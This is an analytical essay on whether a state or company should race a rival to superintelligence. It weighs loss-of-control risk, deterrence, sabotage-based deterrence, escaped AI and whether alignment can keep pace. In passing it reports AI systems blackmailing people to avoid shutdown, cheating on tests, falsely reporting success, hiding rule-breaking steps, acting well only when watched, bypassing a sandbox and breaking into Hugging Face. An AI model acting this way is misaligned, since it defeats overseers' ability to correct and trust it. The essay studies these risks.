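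Reward-seeking comes from the training method. A builder with no competitors would probably see it too if it used the same method, but would have longer to notice the problem and look for a remedy. Broken training tasks are a similar problem. OpenAI says that the scale of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that models can solve every problem in the intended way, and in some cases training rewarded models for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone. A slower builder would probably still have some broken tasks, but could check more of them before training. How much danger would remain without a race therefore depends on how the builder uses the extra time and on whether alignment can be solved with more time.

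In most of the formal models, the builder's risk of losing control is set by assumption. Armstrong and colleagues assume that any developer can reach complete safety by taking enough precautions, and Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that holds back is completely safe, so haste causes all the danger in both models. Gan finds a large benefit in a shared limit on speed, but that result also depends on his assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing.

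The model of Armstrong and colleagues can also show what changes if some danger is unavoidable. For example, two teams could have no information, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, with a 20% chance that even a system built with every precaution causes a disaster.

| | Racing | Standing aside |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's payoff, no unavoidable danger | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Builder's payoff, 20% unavoidable danger | 0.30 | 0.40 |
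| Risk of disaster, no unavoidable danger | 50% | 0% |
| Risk of disaster, 20% unavoidable danger | 60% | 20% |

The unavoidable danger reduces both payoffs by a fifth, so it doesn't change which choice is better for the builder. The belief that powerful AI is inherently hard to control is therefore a weak reason for one builder to drop out while its rival continues, but a much stronger reason for both to agree not to build. The reason to drop out is stronger if, as in Gan's model, every system can cause a disaster, not only the winner's.

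## How much of the rival's threat the defence removes

A builder could reasonably accept some risk of losing control of its own system if the system removed a larger danger. But the system cannot remove more danger than the rival poses. A rival can dominate the builder only if it develops very powerful AI, keeps control of it and gains a decisive advantage. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chances of these steps are 50%, 80% and 40%, each assuming the previous step has happened. The risk of domination is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 16%, and a defence that halved this risk would remove 8 percentage points. If the chance of a decisive advantage were only 10%, the risk would be 4%, and the same defence would remove 2 points.

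### Would a lead be decisive?

The belief that a short lead could decide everything depends on very fast progress. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade unless people agree to slow down. At that rate, a one-year lead equals about ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two to three years would match the equipment gap Aschenbrenner describes in the Gulf War. The American lead over China, which Amodei usually puts at 6 to 12 months at most, would equal five to ten years of ordinary progress.

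Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear power, the leader would have to find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. Aschenbrenner worries that AI could make this possible, as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that such attempts could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For example, a navy that feared better sensors could deploy decoys. The attacker would also need almost complete success, since destroying 95% of 400 warheads would leave 20.

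Fearon adds that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Suppose the leader's AI designs a new weapon at once, but factories need three years to make enough of them. A rival one year behind would then have two years to design countermeasures with equally good AI before the weapons were ready. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to build robot factories, so the dispute is partly about how soon machines can replace people in building machines.

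Fearon is less convincing when he asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. A government that cannot tell what a superintelligence could do has reason to doubt its nuclear deterrent, but it has equal reason to doubt that its own superintelligence would protect it, so this uncertainty does not clearly favour building one.

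If a decisive advantage takes a lead of many generations of AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, it may be unattainable, because catching up is easier than leading. A laggard can train its model on a leading model's answers (distillation) or steal the leading model. AI companies reach only the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. If that is right, the rival could obtain the defensive system built to counter it. Similarly, a Chinese lead would be less dangerous if American spies could steal Chinese models.

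An AI that rapidly improves itself could put one side ahead faster than the other side's spies could help it catch up. But a sudden leap also makes the AI harder to control, so some of the risk of domination by a rival would become a risk of losing control of the AI. That is little comfort to a builder, but it does weaken the case for racing.

Some of what Americans fear from a Chinese lead is also less severe than domination. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarises the argument for beating China to superhuman intelligence as a fear that America would otherwise lose its economic and military dominance. If China became the stronger power but could not disarm the United States, Americans would lose that dominance without being subjugated. The loss would be real but much smaller than permanent subjection, so preventing it would justify much less risk.

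### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, is the leading critic of the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his 2025 finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor public evidence of its investment supports this idea. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), he attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

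Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found other signs in 2025 that no race was under way. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. Leading Chinese companies were still publishing theirs in September 2026, when Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* listed Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as models anyone could download. A state determined to gain a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models. But free models also attract customers, and the government could stop their release at short notice. Public evidence also might not reveal a secret programme.

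The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces Chinese officials' planning for loss of control to a September 2024 safety framework, which said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. A year later, the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 it issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

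In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). The article said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

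A summary of the article on the journal's website, *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), proposes firm safety limits with room for companies to experiment, but the article does not call for a slowdown. The summary recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The article is good evidence that Chinese officials can discuss the danger openly, which an agreement would require, but not that they would give up a chance to lead.

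Chinese companies are openly pursuing self-improving AI. In *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Li (2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, regards it as a critical path to AGI that also creates new risks for human oversight. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes a report titled "The Last AI Built by Humans", by researchers from leading universities and technology companies.

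jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. This matters for their motives, since a company that wants a better product is not trying to dominate anyone. It may matter less for the danger. If self-improvement works as well as its supporters hope, a company could start an intelligence explosion without having planned one, and the Chinese government could then decide what to do with the result.

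Chinese models were close behind the best American ones in the summer of 2026. Zhou reports that Kimi K3, released in July, ranked fourth among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, and concludes that the gap is narrowing. The ranking probably understates the American lead because companies do not release all their models. OpenAI, for example, was already testing a more capable model that month.

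A narrow gap shows that China could compete for superintelligence, but not that its government intends to use it for conquest. The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are likely to keep advancing towards very powerful AI. There is much less evidence of a state project to overpower other countries, although the government might change its aims if it acquired the means.

### Deterring a rival that keeps control

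A second powerful system is most useful against a rival that controls its own AI. If the builder has a comparable system, the rival can no longer count on winning quickly, and each side may be able to defend itself against the other's cyberattacks or new weapons.

Deterrence works only if the rival knows what it faces. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore each believe they would win a war. A builder that keeps its system secret to prevent theft makes this mistake more likely. Even an unfounded fear that the other side's AI could destroy its nuclear forces might make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

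The defence also adds less to the security of a state that already has nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that those weapons would survive, they already deter the rival from conquest, and a second superintelligence would protect mainly against lesser attacks. If he is wrong, the builder's AI might be the only way to restore the balance. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore reduce the size of the threat and the share of it that needs a new defence.

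Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence in which nobody builds superintelligence. Each power would threaten to disable any project that came close, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The builder would need to be able to damage the rival's project, a much smaller task than building its own superintelligence.

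Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in the plan but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build dangerous systems without large data centres. If projects became well defended against sabotage and hacking, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, and one side might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report. Both sides would also have to understand the threat in advance. The plan could allow more time for safety research or an agreement, but it could also lead to war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether that risk is greater than the risk from a race.

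### Stopping an AI that no one controls

A threat of retaliation does little to prevent an accident. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute in August, so Chinese models can also evade containment. If a rival's laboratory lost control of a far more dangerous system, the rival's government might be as alarmed as the builder's.

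The builder could try to prevent this by finishing first and then stopping the rival's project. But forcing a nuclear-armed state to stop would take something close to a decisive advantage. People who think no lead in AI could overpower such a state should also doubt that a lead would let the builder shut down a careless laboratory there. The builder might persuade the rival to stop instead, but it could try that without a superintelligence.

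If the rival's system has already escaped, or another rogue AI is at large, the builder's AI has to contain it. Steven Byrnes argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that this would be hard even with a well-behaved system. This is partly because attacking may be easier than defending. Rendall and colleagues cite his essay among such warnings, and give the example of AI that invents biological weapons. A defender would have to protect whole populations from an attacker who needs to release only one pathogen.

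Fan Yaolin (2026), in *What Kind of Artificial General Intelligence Do We Need?*, describes the same imbalance in computer security, where defenders have to cover every path and an attacker needs only one they missed. Obeying the law further handicaps a defensive AI, because it has to wait for permission from the owner or a government before entering a computer, while a rogue AI can break into any computer it can reach. Giving the defender authority to enter any machine would remove the delay, but would also make it far more dangerous if it turned out to be misaligned.

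National borders would make the task even harder. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped superintelligence could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. The defender would then have to fight a state to remove the AI. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an aligned system may not stay aligned when it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. They think people could hope to stop a misaligned AI only before it became superintelligent.

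People can do a good deal against weaker rogue systems with ordinary tools. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion. The Straits Times reports that American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for this work. But the analysis took place after the attack, and stopping a faster attack in progress might require a system that can act without waiting for people.

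Whether a defensive AI reduces the danger from escapes depends on how likely it is to escape and what share of the rival's escapes it contains. Suppose the rival's system has a 20% chance of escaping, an escape by either system would be equally disastrous, and the two risks are independent. The builder's AI can contain the rival's only if it stays under control. The table shows the share of the rival's escapes that the builder's AI must contain to keep the overall risk at 20%.

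| Chance that the builder's AI escapes | Share of the rival's escapes it must contain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 100% |

A defence that is as likely to escape as the threat cannot reduce the danger, however well it contains the threat, but a much safer system can help even if it usually fails. This favours specialised defensive tools, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws, over an autonomous AI with broad powers.

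Sharing such tools may also do more good than keeping them for national advantage. Qing writes that in 2026 single flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that incompatible reporting rules delayed the response. A builder that fears escaped AI has reason to tell its rival about a flaw quickly, while one that fears domination may want to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. A project meant to guard against both dangers will sometimes have to choose between disclosing a flaw and exploiting it.

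### Would the rival go on anyway?

The builder's programme can also change the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary, so fear of a race may help cause one. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap as Anthropic said Mythos was getting closer to self-improvement. These reactions fit the argument, but they don't show what China would have done if American companies had held back.

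The builder can speed up its rival's progress even if the rival's aims stay the same. A better American model gives Chinese companies a better one to distil or steal, and shows them what is achievable. This effect is easier to predict than a change in a government's beliefs, and tighter security would reduce it.

Supporters of building reply that China would continue anyway. There is good evidence for this about AI in general. After the Hugging Face incident, Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Should Take the Blame for AI That May Slip out of Control?*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, accepted that loss of control was a real risk but rejected any refusal to develop AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. China also has nearly 1,000 large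 language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that Thorbecke cites, and their developers would still have each other as competitors if every American company stopped.

But even a rival that would keep developing AI might do so more slowly, or stop short of the most dangerous systems, if it felt less threatened. The invented figures for domination show how much the rival's response matters. They put the risk at 16% if the builder abstains, assuming a 50% chance that the rival develops very powerful AI. Suppose that building the defence raises this chance, but that the defence then halves the risk of domination.

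| Rival's chance of developing very powerful AI if the builder builds | Risk of domination | Risk that the rival loses control |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no effect) | 8% | 10% |
| 80% | 13% | 16% |
| 100% | 16% | 20% |

If building the defence makes the rival certain to go ahead, the defence does not reduce the risk of domination, and it doubles the risk that the rival's own system escapes. If the rival was certain to go ahead anyway, the risk of domination would be 32% without the defence, and building it would cut that risk by 16 percentage points without making the rival's system more likely to escape.

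## The reply that alignment can be achieved under pressure

Supporters of building can accept that racing is dangerous and still reply that a builder can align its system in time, that is, make it pursue the aims the builder intended. They make four claims:

- Alignment costs little speed, so even a hurried builder can afford it.
- A builder that is ahead can spend part of its lead on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposes.
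- AI can do the safety research itself, and do it quickly.
- Customers and governments reward safe systems, so competition makes AI safer.

A builder doesn't need all four to be true. For example, if alignment took almost no extra time or effort, no builder would have to give up any of its lead to achieve it.

Even if researchers could eventually solve alignment, they have to finish the remaining work within the builder's lead. A six-month lead is little help if the work takes three years. Failures also have to show before they are fatal, or nobody will know what to fix. And the builder has to stop and do the work instead of using its lead to get further ahead.

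### Does alignment slow a builder down?

In early 2025, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was nervous enough to write an internal memo. AI companies were expanding reinforcement learning, and the resulting models cheated on coding tests, lied and, in experiments, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, admits that the memo turned out to be too pessimistic. Later that year, successive Claude models became more capable and also did better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges the result.

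Anthropic used simple measures, some added training data and prompts, to reduce the rate of blackmail and similar misconduct by agents to practically zero. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had an AI agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid ten kinds of failure. About 2,400 training examples brought it close to the released model's scores on those failures, while published recipes for open-weight models use 100 to 1,000 times as much data for alignment. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic calls the model both its best performer and the best-aligned model it has tested.

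This is good evidence that companies need few resources to correct faults they know how to measure. They need far more to establish that no serious fault remains. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one case in a million, the tester needs about three million, and the trials have to resemble the situations the system will meet.

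Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor, thinks companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. He believes safe AI is possible but does not expect companies to build it without regulation. A builder in a close race could easily train on 2,400 examples, but it might be unwilling to hold back a finished model for months while testers look for rare failures.

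### Spending a lead on safety

Gan's model of competing AI companies can illustrate what the pause Aschenbrenner wants might achieve. In his main scenario, safety research adds 0.086 units of knowledge a month, and S units of knowledge multiply the hazard by e^(−S). Without a pause, the cumulative hazard is 1.386, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe. The illustration assumes that a developer pauses for six months before the dangerous period begins, and it ignores any risk during the pause.

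1. The pause adds 6 × 0.086 = 0.516 units of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−0.516), or about 0.60.
2. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to about 0.83.
3. The probability of catastrophe falls to 1 − e^(−0.83), or about 56%.

A year's pause multiplies later hazard by about 0.36 and reduces the probability to about 39%.

These figures illustrate the claim but don't support it, because nobody has measured the 0.086. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability from 75% to 40%, a target he took from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The 39% reproduces that target, and is slightly lower because the calculation ignores risk during the pause. If safety research were half as productive, a 12-month pause would achieve what a six-month pause achieves here, and if researchers learned nothing useful, the probability would stay at 75%.

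Even at Gan's assumed rate, reducing the probability to 10% would take a pause of about two and a half years, and reducing it to 1% would take nearly five. Both pauses are far longer than Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China.

The timing of the pause also matters. Aschenbrenner imagines a delay at a critical moment, when AI is presumably already very capable. In Gan's model, a pause removes the danger of training stronger systems but not the danger of running the current one, which grows with capability. The table applies his formulas to a six-month pause at different points in the takeoff period. It assumes that the two dangers are equally large at every stage and that development resumes at its old pace after the pause.

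| Capability when the pause begins | Catastrophe if the system stays in use | Catastrophe if the pause carries no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start of takeoff | 57% | 56% |
| Halfway | 70% | 62% |
| Three quarters of the way | 86% | 67% |

If the system stays in use, a late pause is worse than no pause, partly because Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, which would last only about another month without the pause. A late pause would look better if more capable models made safety research more productive, which his main scenario leaves out. Still, the builder would probably have to switch the system off to get most of the benefit, and a state that depends on it for defence may refuse to do that for six months.

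A pause also does not reduce the danger from rivals' systems unless the rivals use what the builder learns. Gan's scenario has three companies, each responsible for a third of the danger. If the leader pauses for a year without sharing its findings and the others carry on as before, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, not to 39%.

The pause would remove much of the leader's advantage. In the same scenario, a company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize. That chance falls to 44% if it pauses for six months, and to 33% if it pauses for the full year.

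Faster safety research may not be enough to make the leader stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes restraint easier to sustain, even though it also makes racing less dangerous. But if the hazard rises in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capability. Racing then takes the firms only slightly past the safe level, where the danger is small, so neither has much reason to slow down while the other races.

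The result is different if the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes the safe level. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and the hazard is 5% a year. Permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium if safety advances at more than three quarters of the firms' top speed. So whether better safety research leads to a pause depends partly on how suddenly the danger appears, which nobody knows.

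Promises to spend resources on safety later are also doubtful. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI never kept this promise, and the company disbanded the team in 2024. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company can stop for a while, but Aschenbrenner's plan may need a pause several times as long, when going ahead is most tempting.

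### Can AI do the safety research?

A short lead might be enough if AI could do years of safety research in months. In late 2025 the gain was still modest. Leike mentions an informal poll from around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, in which managers of alignment research said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If their answers were accurate, the tools made the remaining staff 11% to 33% more productive. At best, a team with a six-month lead could then have done as much work as it would in eight months without the tools.

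AI has improved a great deal since then. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. On AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

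Their final scores, regardless of the computing time used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the computing time AI needs to reach a given result is falling quickly, but the results themselves are improving more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check, unlike much of alignment research.

A less encouraging result comes from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes CRUX tests in which AI agents wrote research papers that were rejected. A model may be good at choosing the next experiment on a well-defined task and still be poor at carrying out a whole study.

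Chen and colleagues tested AI agents on alignment research. For each of ten failures, such as deception or giving in to harmful requests, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. They built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

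Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven failures the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the researchers could not. The agents' best method was also the highest-scoring of about 150, so its score was probably due partly to luck. Even so, an agent cost far less than a researcher, at about $4 an hour compared with $150.

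Starting from a human idea did not improve the results of Chen's agents, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that people still play a pivotal role in research by AI agents, especially in coming up with ideas. The findings may differ because Chen's agents tried to improve scores on tests that people had already built, while *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of new tests. AI may therefore be better at raising a score than at deciding what the score should measure.

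That decision is hard even for experts. Anthropic built a set of 92 comparisons between safety research proposals and looked for cases in which researchers agreed. It still estimates that a researcher would agree with the set's answers only 77% of the time.

The monitors also caught Chen's agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the test, and some hid steps that broke the rules. Nobody knows how much cheating the monitors missed. *Aligning Autoresearch* finds that current agents are not good enough at locating this kind of cheating, so AI reviewers may not yet be able to find what the monitors missed.

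In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why success in handling measurable failures may not carry over to superintelligence. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next one is safe, and argue that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it.

Researchers can't safely give a superintelligence a real chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People often get such judgements wrong, and training AI to satisfy human reviewers may leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI agents already make serious mistakes on hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely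 reported success in 29% of samples.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining evidence. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all ten miss the system when it is wrong, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one AI have the same training and blind spots, so they are likely to share such assumptions. A builder might then sincerely report a risk far smaller than the true one.

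In most sciences, later experiments reveal such mistakes, but with a superintelligence the first clear sign could be the disaster. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had tests partly for this reason, so their success doesn't contradict the warning.

AI also speeds up the research that makes systems more capable. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out post-training, a later stage of training, on a smaller model called Luna, on its own and from a fairly vague instruction. If AI doubled the speed of both safety and capability research, the builder would reach each new level of capability in half the time, with the same safety knowledge as before. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if their trend continued and applied to real AI research, the AI Futures Project's median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. Automated research therefore improves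 safety mainly if the builder devotes a larger share of it to safety or holds back capability research.

### Do customers and governments reward safety?

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on job candidates, customers and the media to reward responsible companies. Anthropic used safety as a selling point when it launched Opus 5.5, advertising that the model was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. It was also harder to hijack with hidden instructions than its predecessor. A business that lets an agent work on its files has good reason to pay for these qualities.

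But companies can also sell capable models with known faults. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI launched the model in June with a record score, although OpenAI had disclosed in the system card (the safety report for a new model) that it sometimes cheated. OpenAI limited the first release to trusted partners. The next month, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model. Disclosing the fault was useful to anyone deciding whether to use the model, but it did not stop OpenAI from launching it.

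Governments can impose much larger penalties than customers can. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, the US government had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market with an export-control order. A company that fears such an order has a strong reason to satisfy officials. Whether this makes its AI safer depends on the officials' priorities, and they may care more about foreign access than about loss of control.

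Markets are best at rewarding safety that buyers can observe. If an agent deletes files, customers complain and switch to another product. But a system that behaves well only because it expects to be evaluated, as some of the models tested by Apollo Research and OpenAI did, may look the same as an aligned one until the situation changes. Most of the people harmed by a lasting loss of control would also not be customers, so the product's price would not reflect the danger to them.

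A state that builds an AI for its own defence may have no customers. Its armed forces would still want a system that follows orders, and a history of accidents like those with the Patriot would give them reason to demand better tests. But they would also want a system that defeats the rival's, and in a crisis they might accept one that had passed fewer tests. Competition can therefore improve everyday reliability while doing little to prevent the rare failures that matter most.

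### Is the problem yielding?

Some researchers have become much more optimistic about alignment. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough. A month later, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress.

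Leike makes a more detailed case for optimism, writing that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", though aligning superintelligence is still unsolved and may be extremely difficult. In his view, people need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than solve the problem directly. Because this AI would be only about as capable as a human expert, they could still read and check its work. He expects it to come from a series of small improvements to existing models, which would let Anthropic adjust its safeguards along the way.

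Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague at Anthropic, agrees about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most of them "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes his later admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve it.

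Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". The most pessimistic view is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024), which predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

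These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the optimists mostly describe current models and the pessimists future ones. Both sides can expect audit scores to keep improving for now. The pessimists expect the methods to fail when people can no longer understand what a system is doing, so good scores before then do little to settle the dispute.

Other evidence would be more informative. If Leike is right, AI researchers' experiments should usually replicate, and audits should reveal most kinds of misconduct before they occur in the real world. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, reviewers should increasingly approve work that later turns out to be wrong, especially where there is no clear test. Researchers could look for this now by having non-experts supervise AI on difficult questions and experts check the results.

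The evidence so far is mixed. Leike says that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear measures of success and made little progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising stronger AI had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

The incidents of July 2026 also support both views. Half a year after Leike's essay, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions in the incident at the AI Security Institute. Anthropic has since added impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests, and Opus 5.5 has the best audit scores so far. An optimist can say that the failure came to light in time and the company learned from it. A pessimist can reply that the company broadened its tests only after the failure,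 and might not have had the chance to do so with a more capable system.

Garriga-Alonso argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because progress is smooth and no new model will give anyone a decisive advantage. But when Aschenbrenner argues for building the defence, he assumes that a short lead could be decisive. So if a builder relies on Garriga-Alonso's argument to show that its own AI will be safe, it loses much of its reason to fear its rival's AI.

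How much the builder can learn from its mistakes also depends on how hard it tries. Greenblatt thinks large investments in safety and the political will for countries to coordinate could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. A builder racing its rival may be able to make those investments, but it gives up the coordination by racing.
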